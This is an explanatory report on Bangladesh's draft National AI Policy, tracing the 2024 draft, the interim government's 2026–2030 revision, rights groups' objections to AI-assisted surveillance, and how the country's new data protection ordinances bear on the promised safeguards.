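# Bangladesh's draft National AI Policy: the 2024 text, the interim government's revision and the country's international positions

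## What did the 2024 draft propose, and why did rights groups object?

Bangladesh's National AI Policy is a plan for how the country's ministries, companies and universities should develop and use artificial intelligence. No government has adopted it yet. The Information and Communication Technology Division (the ICT Division), part of the Ministry of Posts, Telecommunications and Information Technology, wrote one version in 2024 (the 2024 draft) and a replacement that came out in January 2026 (the 2026–2030 draft).

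Three governments have handled the policy. The ICT Division wrote the 2024 draft under Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina's Awami League government. A mass uprising ended that government on 5 August 2024, and an unelected interim government under the economist Muhammad Yunus took over within days. It governed without a parliament until the election of February 2026, after which Tarique Rahman became prime minister. In July 2026 Rahman's adviser for telecommunications and information technology, Faqir Mahbub Anam, told a meeting in Shanghai that the government was still drafting a national AI policy, according to The Financial Express' *Bangladesh drafting human-centric AI policy* (2026).

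A policy in Bangladesh sets out what a government intends and gives its departments goals, but it is not a law, so nobody can sue under it and no court can fine a company for ignoring it. Legally binding rules require an act, which parliament passes, or an ordinance, which the executive makes when no parliament is sitting and which lapses unless parliament later passes it. Human Rights Watch's *Joint Statement on Emerging Digital Laws in Bangladesh* (2025), issued by six organisations, reminded the interim government that under Article 93(1) of the constitution an ordinance can do only what an act of parliament could lawfully do.

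### The 2020 strategy and "Smart Bangladesh"

The ICT Division's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* dates from March 2020, before the division had an AI policy. A working version, titled *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence of Bangladesh*, listed seven priority sectors: public services, manufacturing, agriculture, transport, education, finance and health. It also had six "pillars", including research, workforce skills, and ethics and regulation, each with an action plan and a lead ministry. Its roadmap ran from 2019 to 2024, starting with an AI task force and including a step for making law and policy. The final version had eight sectors and a roadmap to 2025, according to Honda, Ahmed and Ramesh Vasudevan (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence in Education Across Bangladesh*.

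Policy Magazine's *Bangladesh’s AI Moment* reports that "almost none" of the roadmaps materialised, and attributes this partly to political disruption but more to the lack of binding institutional commitments. Honda and colleagues, who looked only at education, found some progress, including teacher training, a few university AI laboratories and a National AI Institute that opened in 2023, but not much public information about what the institutes had produced. If Policy Magazine's diagnosis is right, the main question about the 2024 draft is whether it would have bound any institution to act.

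The 2024 draft also took much of its vocabulary from Smart Bangladesh, the Awami League government's development programme to 2041. The programme followed "Digital Bangladesh", an earlier drive to put public services online and bring them to villages through local digital centres. AI was supposed to help with every part of Smart Bangladesh. Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2024* (2024), a guide for lawyers, lists the programme's four pillars (citizens, government, economy and society) and counts 15 themes under them, including a "Smart Judiciary".

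### What the ICT Division proposed

The 2024 draft set out a vision of Bangladesh as a pioneer in AI, using the technology to build Smart Bangladesh. Most of its objectives were economic or administrative: faster growth, public services tailored to the individual, data-driven policymaking in every sector, a workforce able to use and build AI, and research funding. The final objective was an ethical framework, with regulation to uphold human rights. The Daily Star's *Govt drafts AI policy to tap its potential, tackle concerns* reported these aims when the draft was new.

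The draft then set out six principles, which are listed in The Business Standard's *Draft by Sept to enact law checking AI misuse* (2024). The first was fairness, so that AI would serve all citizens equally. The second was transparency, with someone accountable for what a system does. Under the other four, AI should be safe and hard to break or misuse, do little harm to the environment, be developed by Bangladesh with partners at home and abroad, and keep human beings at its centre.

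Two of the six principles had substance for citizens. Under the transparency principle, people should be able to understand how an AI system reached a decision and challenge it. The human-centred principle, clause 3.6, covered the rule of law, human rights and dignity, with human oversight "where necessary".

The longest part of the draft covered ten priority sectors. The working version of the 2020 strategy had seven, and the additions were telecommunications, data governance and surveillance (a single heading), the environment, and science and research. The ICT Division listed uses it wanted in each sector. Farmers would get forecasts of crop disease and market demand, and banks would use AI for credit scoring. In education, Honda and colleagues picked out personalised learning, AI and data clubs, and systems for matching people to jobs. The courts would use AI for scheduling and transcription,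 and also to predict the outcomes of cases and recommend points of law to judges. These last two uses are much more sensitive than the rest, but the draft put them in the same list as scheduling.

The ICT Division would work with other ministries, industry, academia and civil society to set up a National Artificial Intelligence Center of Excellence (NAICE) to run all this. NAICE would coordinate AI projects, track them against performance indicators and study their social, economic and environmental effects. It would keep regulation in proportion to risk, create a committee to monitor ethical conduct in the public and private sectors, and check compliance through regular audits.

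The draft also proposed a High-Level National AI Advisory Council to guide the work in each sector, but it is unclear whether NAICE would answer to the council or the council to NAICE. The draft gave NAICE the job of forming the council, while The Daily Star reported that the government would form it. A corporate lawyer, writing in The Daily Star's *An Overview of Bangladesh National Artificial Intelligence Policy 2024*, described NAICE as working under the council's guidance. These accounts are compatible if NAICE convenes the council and then takes its advice, but NAICE would then be choosing its own supervisors, which would weaken their oversight.

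The draft set out its safeguards in a chapter on challenges. Under these, developers should leave the final decision with people, prepare fallback plans, prevent unintended bias and document their datasets and algorithms. Public bodies should assess risks when they buy AI systems and keep checking for new risks afterwards. The government should set national standards for managing risk. On privacy, the ICT Division wanted developers to train models on as little sensitive data as possible, obtain valid consent, and encrypt or anonymise personal data. Users would have a way to flag privacy problems.

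### Which duties would have bound anyone

Karmakar, whose 2024 law article Honda and colleagues summarise, thought the 2024 draft improved on the 2020 strategy because it contained clear steps for implementation. The draft did assign more tasks than the strategy, but most were for the government itself, and no law backed those that extended beyond it.

| Provision | Who would have to act | What force it would have |
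|---|---|---|
| Setting up NAICE and the council | ICT Division | An instruction within government, possible without a new law |
| AI plans with time-bound goals | Each ministry | The same, with each ministry choosing its own goals |
| Responsible AI in public procurement | Suppliers to the state | Could bind a supplier if a ministry wrote it into the contract |
| Audits and ethics monitoring of private firms | NAICE and its committee | An aim, until an act or ordinance obliges firms to submit |
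| Consent and limits on sensitive data | Anyone building or running AI systems | An aim, unless personal data law imposes the same duty |

Procurement is an exception because a ministry can refuse, without anyone's permission, to buy a system whose maker will not document it. The draft amounted to advice for a private bank or hospital that builds its own system.

The ICT Division left the rules on ethics, data retention, certification, intellectual property and legal access to data to a new National Strategy for AI, which officials would update every two years. Deferring them was sensible in that AI changes faster than most governments can rewrite a policy. But a strategy has no more legal force than a policy, and the previous strategy had gone largely unimplemented.

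### When the text appeared

Rights groups were citing the 2024 draft by clause number on 3 April 2024, so the text was in circulation by then. The next day, The Business Standard reported that the government had drawn it up earlier that year. The Daily Star makes the date less clear. It said the ICT Division had "recently" published the draft, but its article must date from June 2024 or later because it also covers the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index, released that month. Honda and colleagues describe the draft as it stood in October 2024, two months after the government that drafted it fell.

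These dates seem more likely to reflect one document that people came across at different times than successive versions. The ten sectors in The Business Standard's April report match the ten that Honda and colleagues counted, and the central body is the same. The wording may still have changed slightly, which matters a little because the rights groups were commenting on the text of early April.

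None of the versions took effect. Chambers and Partners wrote that the government had "adopted" the policy, then called it a draft in the next sentence. It was a draft, and Hasan confirms in *Draft AI policy targets innovation, better public services* that the government never finalised it.

### The objection of April 2024

Transparency International Bangladesh (TIB), the national branch of the anti-corruption organisation, and Article 19, which campaigns for freedom of expression, issued a joint statement on 3 April. In TIB's *Involve all stakeholders, including rights organisations* (2024), they welcomed the idea of an AI policy but objected to how the ICT Division had drafted it and to much of its content.

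Their first complaint was that the government had excluded civil society, especially groups working on citizens' rights and the rule of law, from both the drafting and a discussion meeting that week. The two groups dated the meeting to 3 April, whereas DigiBangla Tech (2024) and The Business Standard put it on Thursday 4 April. The draft names civil society as a future partner in setting up NAICE, but it doesn't show who took part in writing it. The Business Standard's report on the meeting is better evidence, and it fits the complaint. It counted some 26 stakeholders "representing industry and academia", along with the law minister, the state minister for ICT, the head of the telecommunications regulator and two senior civil servants, but mentioned no rights group.

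The groups also objected that almost every member of the advisory council, including its chairperson, would represent some part of government. The ICT Division listed the members in an annexure, but this report relies on the groups' joint statement for that information. If the two groups counted correctly, the council would have consisted mostly of officials advising other officials on a policy under which the state would be one of the largest users of AI. The tasks the draft gave the council did not include any requirement for outside members or independent appointments.

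The statement was partly right about human rights. The groups credited the ICT Division for clause 3.6 but said rights were completely absent from other key parts, namely the priority sectors, the implementation plan and the chapter on challenges. That was an overstatement, because the chapter on challenges had a line about respecting fundamental rights when AI supports human decisions. Human rights also appeared among the objectives. The complaint is much stronger for the priority sectors, where the ICT Division listed what the state would do with AI. The draft attached no rights conditions to uses there such as giving judges predicted verdicts or scanning camera feeds.

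Clause 4.2.6 caused the most alarm. Under it, the state would use AI to detect threats and strengthen national security, intelligence and surveillance, including by analysing surveillance feeds to identify targets, raise alerts and respond to incidents. Transparency International Bangladesh and Article 19 accepted national security as a legitimate goal but feared that such a system would lead to a "police state". They wanted the ICT Division to redraft the whole policy without any surveillance measures.

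The clause largely matches their description. It did not mention a court or a warrant, and it set no limit on whose feeds the system could analyse. Two neighbouring provisions that the statement did not mention also provided for monitoring. One proposed using AI to combine data from many sources and spot early signs of trends with "negative implications", a phrase that could cover a cholera outbreak or a street protest. The other, under smart cities, proposed "smart surveillance" for public safety.

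Clause 4.2.6 would not have made any new surveillance lawful, because a policy grants no legal powers, but the security agencies already had the powers they needed. *Bangladesh Surveillance of Protesters* (2025), a report by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), describes a national monitoring centre, the NTMC, that gives the police, military intelligence and other security agencies extensive and unchecked access to surveillance information. The Bangladesh Telecommunications Regulation Act of 2001 has allowed these agencies to intercept communications without a warrant on grounds of national security or public order. They lacked the capacity to make sense of everything they could collect, and clause 4.2.6 would have directed public money to building that capacity. Deleting the clause would have left the interception powers in place.

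### Two later misreadings

The corporate lawyer in The Daily Star's *Overview* wrote that the policy gave no details on the use of AI in defence and national security. This seems fair on defence, since the ten sectors did not include the armed forces, but it is wrong on national security, which clause 4.2.6 named as a purpose and gave several uses for. A stronger objection would have been that the draft did not say which agency would run the system, under what law, or who would check it. The lawyer also wrote that the draft offered no significant guidance on organised cybercrime of the kind that hit Bangladesh Bank, the central bank. That criticism is right, because the draft's security measures, such as incident response plans and regular security audits, were meant to protect AI systems from attack.

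The 2024 draft, as it circulated, contains no exemption for law enforcement and intelligence agencies, although academic writing has attributed one to it. That writing cites a February 2025 joint statement in which Human Rights Watch, Article 19 and four other organisations objected to broad exemptions for those agencies in the draft Personal Data Protection Ordinance, a separate text about how organisations may collect and use personal data. The six organisations did not discuss the AI policy. An exemption in the AI policy would have had no apparent purpose, because the draft placed no enforceable duty on the security agencies, and clause 4.2.6 invited them to use more AI.

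### Bias and training data

The joint statement contained little about errors in AI systems themselves. Amio Galib Chowdhury, a graduate student at Texas State University, criticised the draft on this point in 2025 in a Daily Star article, *National AI Policy must address vulnerabilities of artificial intelligence*. Section 6.1.4 of the draft opposed prejudice, bias and discrimination, but Chowdhury found no specific guidance on diversifying training data, where much bias begins. One example in the article was an Amazon recruitment tool that learned from ten years of mostly male applications and marked down CVs containing the word "women".

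Developers mostly train AI on data from richer countries, so a diagnostic system that works well there may do worse on Bangladeshi patients, whose diet, climate and genetic background the data barely covers. Chowdhury wanted the government to supervise the building of a representative national dataset. The closest provisions in the draft called for documenting datasets and having experts assess their type and scope. These would have shown what was in the data without requiring anyone to fill the gaps. Chowdhury acknowledged that the legal framework was supposed to come later, in the new strategy, but still thought the policy should have been more explicit.

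### The promised AI Act

Ministers planned a law that could have made some of this legally binding. On 21 March 2024 the law minister, Anisul Huq, told journalists that the government would have a draft by September, according to *Draft of law on AI and its use to be formulated by September*. Huq repeated the promise at the meeting on 4 April, the day after the rights groups' statement, and added that the act should be in line with the draft policy. Zunaid Ahmed Palak, the state minister for ICT, said its four priorities were regulation, innovation, facilitation and collaboration.

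Palak's examples of harm were deepfakes, including a video that presented a newly built technology park as an abandoned building. The act would protect users from such content and help punish its makers. These are harms that private individuals cause with AI, whereas the rights groups had been writing about the state. Huq warned that overregulation might keep the country from using AI to reach Smart Bangladesh by 2041. The Business Standard reported no answer from either minister on clause 4.2.6 or the make-up of the council. The stakeholders present asked for rules on human oversight, privacy and non-discrimination, and for consistency with American and European law.

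The government fell a month before its own deadline, and no AI Act followed. *Why Bangladesh must legislate AI before it's too late*, a later commentary in The Business Standard, still urged the country to begin with a white paper.

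## What would the interim government's draft change, and what became of it?

The interim government left the 2024 draft unfinished and had the ICT Division write a replacement during 2025. The division published the 2026–2030 draft for comment on 28 January 2026, fifteen days before the election that would end the government's term. The new draft sorts AI systems by risk, as European Union law does, and would ban mass surveillance, which the 2024 draft had proposed to strengthen with AI.

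### How the ICT Division prepared it

The groundwork began with a method for judging how ready a country is for AI, developed by UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. In February 2025 the ICT Division published a draft digital strategy that drew on a summary of this method, according to DigiBanglaTech's *ICT Division Unveils Draft of National Digital Transformation Strategy and Roadmap* (2025). Faiz Ahmad Taiyeb, who ran telecommunications and IT policy for Yunus, edited the draft strategy. The full readiness assessment of Bangladesh, UNDP's *BANGLADESH Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025), is dated 23 November.

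The assessment found that Bangladesh had made solid progress in online government and that public trust in digital services was high. Digital Watch's *Bangladesh unveils national roadmap for ethical AI development* lists the country's main gaps as patchy connectivity, digital divides, limited computing capacity, and weak data protection and cybersecurity. Anil Wasif, a public servant in Ontario who wrote the Policy Magazine column, adds fragmented government data, outdated curricula, severe gender disparities in the AI workforce and a near absence of teaching on AI ethics. The assessment set out 15 priority actions, but Wasif could not see how the draft's provisions related to them. Taiyeb told Hasan that the draft did tackle the risks UNESCO had raised, but that other laws on cybersecurity and data protection were also dealing with many of them.

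Five weeks after the assessment came out, ICT secretary Shish Haider Chowdhury said that work on the policy was at an advanced stage and promised the policy before the election, according to DigiBanglaTech's *National AI Policy to Be Finalized Ahead of Election* (2025). That left the drafters little time to absorb the published findings, though they may well have seen them early, since the ICT Division helped produce them.

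Nazam Laila, who had just finished a doctorate at SOAS in London on digital power in Bangladesh's gig economy, co-wrote and edited the text with a group of national experts, according to the university. Laila wanted Bangladeshis to "build, own, and govern" AI systems instead of consuming foreign ones, and digital sovereignty is a theme of the draft. The draft also drew on foreign advice. Chowdhury and Das (2026), in *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce*, report that Bangladesh worked with UNESCO and with GIZ, Germany's development agency.

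Officials gave two conflicting explanations for starting again so soon. Taiyeb said the 2024 draft had focused mainly on infrastructure, whereas the new one dealt with practical problems of service delivery. Two days after that interview appeared, the ICT Division said the opposite in a press release, reproduced in DigiBanglaTech's *Draft National AI Policy Released for Public Review and Feedback* (2026). It described the 2024 draft as "largely service-oriented" and tied to Smart Bangladesh, and said the new one put the foundations first. The ICT Division's account fits the 2024 text better, because that draft has a long list of uses by sector. The division also gave the political reason, that the old draft belonged to the fallen government's programme.

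### What the draft would ban

The draft sorts AI systems into four tiers: prohibited, high-risk, limited-risk and low-risk. Accounts of the top tier differ.

| Use | Hasan | Policy Magazine | ICT Division's press release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social scoring (rating citizens by their conduct) | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Surveillance | Bans "indiscriminate biometric surveillance" | Bans real-time biometric surveillance in public spaces | Bans "mass surveillance" |
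| Deepfakes meant to disrupt elections or democracy | Banned | Not listed | Deepfakes appear as a crime to combat, not among the bans |
| AI-enabled weapons | Not listed | Banned | Not listed |

The press release gives its two bans as examples, so each account may list only some of the bans. The wording of the surveillance ban matters more than the length of the list. A ban on real-time biometric surveillance would let the police film a protest and run face recognition on the recording later, while a ban on indiscriminate surveillance might let them scan a crowd live if they were looking for named people. Either version would still be a large change from clause 4.2.6 of the 2024 draft.

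The draft also bars the government from labelling political speech, criticism or journalism as harmful AI content, according to the Bangla newspaper Naya Diganta's article *দেশ বদলাবে নাকি বাড়াবে নতুন ঝুঁকি* ("Will it change the country or add new risks?"). Critics told the paper that vague clauses on deepfakes and disinformation could still be used to suppress dissent. Their fear has a precedent in the Awami League government's Digital Security Act, which the authorities widely used to arrest journalists and opponents.

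### One credit tool, from classification to compensation

Most of the draft's duties apply to the high-risk tier. Hasan lists credit assessment as a high-risk use, along with healthcare and law enforcement. The press release lists employment and public services but leaves out credit. If a bank in Dhaka bought an AI system to score loan applicants, neither account identifies who would assign the system to a tier. It could be the bank, the central bank or a new agency, and a bank that classified its own system would have an obvious reason to choose a lower tier.

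The bank would then have to carry out an algorithmic impact assessment, a documented study of the harm the system could do. For a credit tool, this would presumably mean checking whether it rejects women or rural borrowers more often than others with similar finances. The published accounts leave open who would review the assessment, whether the bank would have to publish it, and whether a bad result would stop the launch.

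A person must oversee the tool once it is running. Wasif writes that people would also have the right to get an explanation of an automated decision about them, to contest it and to have a person review it. The shopkeeper could therefore ask why the bank refused the loan and have a loan officer look again. The 2024 draft included the rights to an explanation and to contest a decision as a principle.

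If the tool turned out to be biased, the Independent Oversight Committee could audit it and recommend its suspension. Hasan does not say who would receive the recommendation or whether they would have to follow it. Chowdhury and Das describe the committee as having "quasi-judicial powers", meaning it could rule on disputes somewhat like a court, a much stronger power than making recommendations. Parliament would have to settle this in the act creating the committee. Nobody had drafted that act when Wasif wrote in January.

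Compensation would be based on strict liability, under which the injured person does not have to prove fault. The deployer, here the bank, would be liable even if another company built the tool. Hasan says deployers answer for harm "regardless of intent", which leaves some doubt about whether liability would be strict, because negligence doesn't depend on intent either but still requires proof of carelessness. Even under strict liability, the shopkeeper would have to show that the refusal caused a loss, and lost profit on stock the shopkeeper never bought is hard to prove.

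Until parliament turns the liability rule into law, the shopkeeper would have to rely on whatever banking, contract or data protection law already offers.

### The coordinating agency and the timetable

The National Data Governance and Innovation Agency (NDGIA) would coordinate all this, while existing ministries would supervise AI in their own sectors. Wasif found that the draft refers to the agency throughout but gives no date for setting it up and no estimate of the staff or skills it would need.

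The data authority's name is unsettled. PPC Land's *Bangladesh finalizes comprehensive data protection ordinance draft* calls the enforcement body in an earlier data protection draft the National Data Governance and Interoperability Authority, which has the same initials. Prothom Alo's *Govt issues gazettes of 2 landmark ordinances on data protection, governance* reports that the National Data Management Ordinance 2025 (NDMO), on how government holds and shares data, provides for a "national data management authority". Officials and companies often say National Data Governance Authority. These names probably all refer to one body. The Financial Express' *Data protection entities to face strict accountability* reported that Taiyeb planned six specialised wings for the data authority, one of them for AI policy. The government is unlikely to have wanted a second data agency to do the same work.

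If so, the NDGIA's legal basis is the NDMO, and the authority could exist without the AI policy. Before leaving office, however, Taiyeb spoke only of an initiative to establish it, according to *Govt prepares combined legal framework on data protection*, a report by the state news agency BSS. In August 2026 members of the American Chamber of Commerce in Bangladesh were still asking for its "early formation", according to BSS's *Rehan Asif Asad outlines govt’s five priorities for ICT, telecom* (2026), so it was evidently not yet operating. The Daily Observer (2026) had already criticised the authority in June for its lack of institutional independence. That weakness would also affect its oversight of AI, because it would have to supervise systems run by other parts of the state.

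Wasif had a higher opinion of the timetable. It includes annual reports, a compulsory review in 2028 and a sunset clause, under which the policy lapses unless the government renews it by 2030. Hasan instead writes that a permanent Artificial Intelligence Act would replace the policy in 2030. Both accounts could be right if the act is the plan and renewal is the fallback. According to Naya Diganta's article, a full law is unlikely before 2028, which leaves a legal vacuum until then.

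### Money, processors and a Bangla model

The draft's AI Innovation Fund would provide Tk 200–250 crore (Tk 2–2.5 billion, or about $16–20 million at Tk 122 to the dollar) through 2030 for research, development and commercial products. Over five years, that is $3–4 million a year for a country of more than 170 million people. Rwanda, with less than a tenth of the population, put the cost of implementing its own AI policy at $76.5 million over five years and had raised $1.2 million of that by 2023, according to Chowdhury and Das. The comparison is loose because Rwanda's figure covers the whole policy, but it suggests that Bangladesh's fund is small and that even this amount may not materialize.

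The draft proposes a "National AI Compute Strategy", under which the government would buy graphics processors, the chips that train and run most AI models, and host them at the National Data Center. Researchers and agencies would share them instead of each buying their own. Startups and universities would get tax and customs relief on imported servers. Sharing processors is a sensible response to the shortage that the readiness assessment found, though someone will have to decide which users get priority.

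The most ambitious project is a national large language model in Bangla, which Hasan compares to ChatGPT and Gemini. The fund could not pay for a model on that scale, but it could pay to adapt a freely available model to Bangla, which may be all that public services need. Wasif, who says only one company, Hishab, produces Bangla language models, complained that the draft mentions Bangla AI without explaining how to develop it.

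The draft also proposes a regulatory sandbox, which would need a working regulator to run it. In a sandbox, companies test new products under a regulator's supervision, usually with some rules relaxed.

### Where the job-loss figures come from

The draft's case for retraining workers is based on estimates that automation may threaten up to 60.8% of jobs in the garment industry, about 2.7 million workers, and 5.38 million low-skilled jobs across all sectors by 2041. But AI could also raise productivity by 4.3%. Hasan reports the figures without a source. Naya Diganta attributes the garment figures to the UN's International Labour Organization (ILO) but does not name a study or a year.

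Naya Diganta also rounds the larger number to 5.4 million and treats it as what the garment figure could reach by 2041. If 2.7 million workers are 60.8% of the total, the industry employs about 4.4 million people, so it would have to expand a great deal for that to be right. Hasan's reading, in which 5.38 million covers every sector, makes sense.

Without a date for the study, it is hard to know whether its figures measure automation by machines such as sewing robots, which threaten machinists' jobs, or by language models, which threaten the work of clerks and freelancers. Naya Diganta reports that Bangladeshi freelancers are already losing data-entry work to AI. The draft's remedies are retraining programmes and AI lessons from grades 8 and 9, though the lessons would not help machinists who are already adults.

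### The critics, and what the government could answer

Wasif liked the draft's rules but doubted that anyone would build the institutions to apply them, because the 2020 strategy had produced no results. The ICT Division's press release partly addresses this doubt by presenting the interim government's data ordinances as the policy's legal and technological foundation. Wasif also acknowledged that leaving each sector to its existing ministry follows World Bank advice for countries with few regulators.

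The objection from Chowdhury and Das, both former Bangladeshi civil servants, is harder to answer because it is about staff. They count seven regulatory bodies in the draft. New bodies in Bangladesh start with officials on loan from other ministries, and Chowdhury and Das expect the data authority to open with about a dozen from the ICT Division, most with no background in machine learning. The European Union's AI Office alone has about 140 people, and the EU still fell behind its own timetable. Chowdhury and Das would start with one well-funded regulator, government databases that can exchange data, training for civil servants, and two or three sectors instead of the whole economy.

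Md Ashraful Goni, who teaches at Stony Brook University in New York, worried instead that the rules would work and burden young companies. He praised the draft for putting ethics before rapid commercialisation but told Hasan that impact assessments and central oversight could slow innovation if the state lacked technical capacity. The tiers partly address this concern, since a startup selling crop forecasts would probably escape the heavy duties. They would still apply to startups in credit or health, where small firms might do the most good. If Chowdhury and Das are right about enforcement, the burden would fall mainly on firms that comply voluntarily.

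Policzer, Mohamed and Moriarity (2026) accept the draft and try to add detail to it in *Governing AI-enabled service delivery in Bangladesh*, a student report from McGill University. They recommend impact assessments before and after a government service starts using an AI system. A later assessment can catch errors like those of a system that used mobile phone data to find households eligible for social protection and correctly identified only 32% of them, according to *World Bank*, MEA Tech Watch's summary of the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*.

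The students' second proposal is a procurement standard. A ministry would buy an AI system only if it worked in Bangla, regional dialects and minority languages, and suppliers would report accuracy separately for different groups. This is practical because procurement terms need neither a new law nor the NDGIA. The students also want trusted local intermediaries to help people who rarely use digital services. Their report is not wholly independent of Wasif's critique, because BacharLorai, a non-profit that Wasif co-owns and manages, set their question.

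The ICT Division opened an online page for feedback on the draft on 28 January. A week later, the ICT secretary told a meeting in Kuwait that the policy would "hopefully" be in place within February (Hossain, 2026, *Bangladesh pledges maiden AI policy at DCO General Assembly in Kuwait*). That left at most a month to collect comments and revise the text. The interim government had handled other digital rules similarly. The Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies and civil society groups, objected in its *GNI Statement on Digital Policy Reforms in Bangladesh* that an overhaul of telecommunications law had received a ten-day consultation without prior notice, and that the cabinet had then approved a revised version that nobody outside government had seen.

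### After the election

No policy had been adopted by the end of February. The elected government has neither adopted the 2026–2030 draft nor said it is dropping it, and its descriptions of the policy's progress are hard to reconcile. On 15 July 2026 an adviser to the prime minister said the government was "planning to prepare" a national AI policy, according to The Daily Star's *AI policy* (2026). Three days later in Shanghai, Faqir Mahbub Anam, whom BSS's *Bangladesh formulating human-centric national AI Policy* (2026) identifies as the minister for telecommunications and information technology, said work on a policy was progressing rapidly. Anam also mentioned guidelines for AI in the public sector and a set of regional AI centres of excellence, whereas the 2024 draft had proposed a single national centre.

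The timetable moved again in August. According to BSS, Rehan Asif Asad, the prime minister's adviser on the same portfolio, told the American Chamber of Commerce that a joint team from government, business, universities and research would begin formulating the policy in the fourth quarter. That conflicts with Anam's July account of rapid progress, unless Anam was counting the interim government's work and Asad was not.

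The work had begun by 5 November, according to President Mirza Fakhrul Islam Alamgir, who was opening an AI business summit in Dhaka. The Bangladesh Today's *President calls for making Bangladesh capable of AI adoption, innovation* (2026) quotes him as saying that the policy "emphasises ethics, human rights, risk-based regulation and responsible use", and that the government was also developing AI based on Bangla. Both ideas are central to the January draft, so the new team may be reusing parts of it. In their reported remarks, neither Asad nor the president mentioned that draft or committed the government to its bans, strict liability or oversight committee.

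## Do Bangladesh's data laws support the safeguards the AI policy promises?

The 2026–2030 draft promises people rights over automated decisions, but only a statute could make those rights enforceable. The constitution offers little help because Article 43 covers physical intrusion and the secrecy of communications, and the courts have not used it to establish a wider right to data protection, according to comments Md Toriqul Islam, who teaches law at Independent University, Bangladesh, made to the Dhaka Law Review.

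The interim government issued four ordinances that affect these safeguards: the Personal Data Protection Ordinance (PDPO), the National Data Management Ordinance (NDMO), the Cyber Security Ordinance and an amendment to telecommunications law. Parliament turned all four into acts in April 2026. The first two support some of the draft AI policy's privacy promises, mainly by protecting people from private companies. The other two give the state surveillance powers that a policy cannot override.

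### From the 2024 bill to two ordinances

The Awami League government began work on a data protection law in 2019. Its cabinet approved a bill in November 2023, but the bill had not yet gone before parliament when the rights groups Transparency International Bangladesh and Article 19 reviewed it on 28 April 2024. In their review, *Personal Data Protection Act, 2024 (draft)* (2024), they credited the government with consulting them and accepting many suggestions, but called the exercise a "number game" because officials had passed over the suggestions that protected fundamental rights.

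The groups' main worry was who would enforce the law. The government would appoint both the Data Protection Board and the body hearing appeals against it, and section 65 let ministers give the Board binding instructions. Section 10 let the state access personal data for national security or criminal investigation without a judge's approval. Sections 33 and 34 exempted tax collection, law enforcement, undefined "regulatory functions" and any other purpose the government might add. The government could also decide which data was "classified" and so had to stay in the country. The groups asked for an independent commission, judicial approval for access and a phased start.

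The bill never became law, but the interim government's new draft drew heavily on it, according to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Statement on Recent Digital Regulations in Bangladesh* of February 2025. Officials described a version as final in May, yet the text that the cabinet approved on 9 October was significantly different, according to Mohammad Ershadul Karim of the University of Malaya, quoted in Prothom Alo's *Personal data protection ordinance*. Bangladesh Government Press' *Extraordinary Gazette of November 2025* (2025) lists the NDMO as Ordinance 60 of 2025 and the PDPO as Ordinance 61, both dated 6 November.

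### What the PDPO requires

Anyone who wants to collect, store, transfer or use personal data must normally get the person's explicit consent. This should include using the data to train an AI model, so the law now requires the consent that the 2024 AI draft could only recommend. People can also see, correct and delete their data and restrict automated decisions based on it, as Prothom Alo reported when the ordinance appeared. The lawyers Mahbub and Jamil, who summarised the text before it was published, add that companies may not keep data longer than its original purpose requires and that some must have independent audits.

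Section 24 lifts the consent requirement on grounds including national security, crime control, taxation, public health emergencies and "public interest". The exemptions must be proportionate, and the data authority can review them. Islam thinks this review is weak because section 49 lets the government give the authority binding directions, and no judge has to approve an exemption.

Section 15(4) can also exempt private companies from duties that would take disproportionate effort or expense. Transparency International Bangladesh (TIB) calls this exemption "a deceptive loophole". An AI developer could plausibly rely on it, since removing one person's data from a trained model can require retraining it.

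Lawyers disagree about whether the PDPO limits the use of data to the purpose for which it was collected. Karim and TIB say the drafters left out this principle, while Islam finds it in sections 5 and 24. In *New data laws in Bangladesh*, the commercial lawyer Sajid Hossain offers a way to reconcile these readings, saying that the ordinances place no explicit general duty on the state to limit its use of data in this way. If that is right, a ministry could reuse old records in a new AI system without breaking any general rule.

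The storage rules have changed since October 2025. Mahbub and Jamil wrote that "confidential" and "restricted" data, the two most protected classes, had to stay within Bangladesh's jurisdiction. Taiyeb insisted that this meant the data had to be within reach of Bangladeshi courts, but didn't have to be on a server in the country. In the open letter *Clarification and Further Engagement on PDPO and NDGO* (DigiBanglaTech, 2025), he called reports that all data must stay in Bangladesh "100% incorrect".

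On 5 February 2026, however, the government amended the ordinance to require a real-time copy inside Bangladesh of any restricted data held in the cloud and any data processed by critical infrastructure, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President implemented Personal Data Protection (Amendment) Ordinance, 2026*. Companies may still process the data abroad. A local copy keeps records available if a foreign service fails, but it also gives hackers a second target and makes the data easy for the state to access.

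Mahbub and Jamil report fines of 1–2% of annual turnover, or 2–5% for "significant" data holders, and up to seven years in prison for serious offences. Taiyeb denied that the ordinance "forces" a 5% penalty, but 5% could still be the maximum. The February amendment removed imprisonment from section 48, which covers company directors. A ministry has no turnover on which to base a fine, but Prothom Alo reports that individual officials can be fined and tried before a tribunal.

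These penalties may not apply yet. Greenleaf and Al Razi, in *Bangladesh’s unconventional data privacy Ordinance*, say that most of the PDPO took effect immediately, but not the chief data officer rule or sections 31–46, which cover complaints and offences. The government allowed an 18-month transition. Counted from 6 November 2025, it would end in May 2027, unless parliament changed the schedule.

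### What the NDMO adds

The NDMO is mostly about moving data around government. It provides for an exchange through which public bodies and companies can share data for approved purposes, and a single digital identity for public services. Hossain describes an "identity layer" linking a person's national ID, passport, tax number and other registers. Under Section 3, the ordinance overrides any other law or contract on these matters, so a company might have to hand over its customers' data despite promising them privacy.

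The NDMO also creates the data authority that enforces the PDPO, which is probably the same body as the NDGIA in the AI draft. The authority belongs to the Prime Minister's Office. It designs and runs the state's data systems under section 23, and punishes those who break the rules under sections 42–45. Hossain compares it to a referee who is also playing. A five-member committee made up entirely of officials or government appointees helps select the authority's leaders.

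A body that built the data exchange will be reluctant to find fault with an AI system running on it. Taiyeb's own open letter supports the critics, because it described the authority as primarily a mechanism for coordinating data within government. That role suits an office under the prime minister, but it is a poor basis for policing ministries.

### The objections and the government's case

Transparency International Bangladesh (TIB) objected two days after the cabinet's approval. In *Haste in Finalizing the Personal Data Protection Ordinance* (2025), its director, Iftekharuzzaman, said the government had begun with open consultation and then approved the last draft in secret. TIB wanted both ordinances suspended and objected most strongly to agencies having access to data servers without a court's approval.

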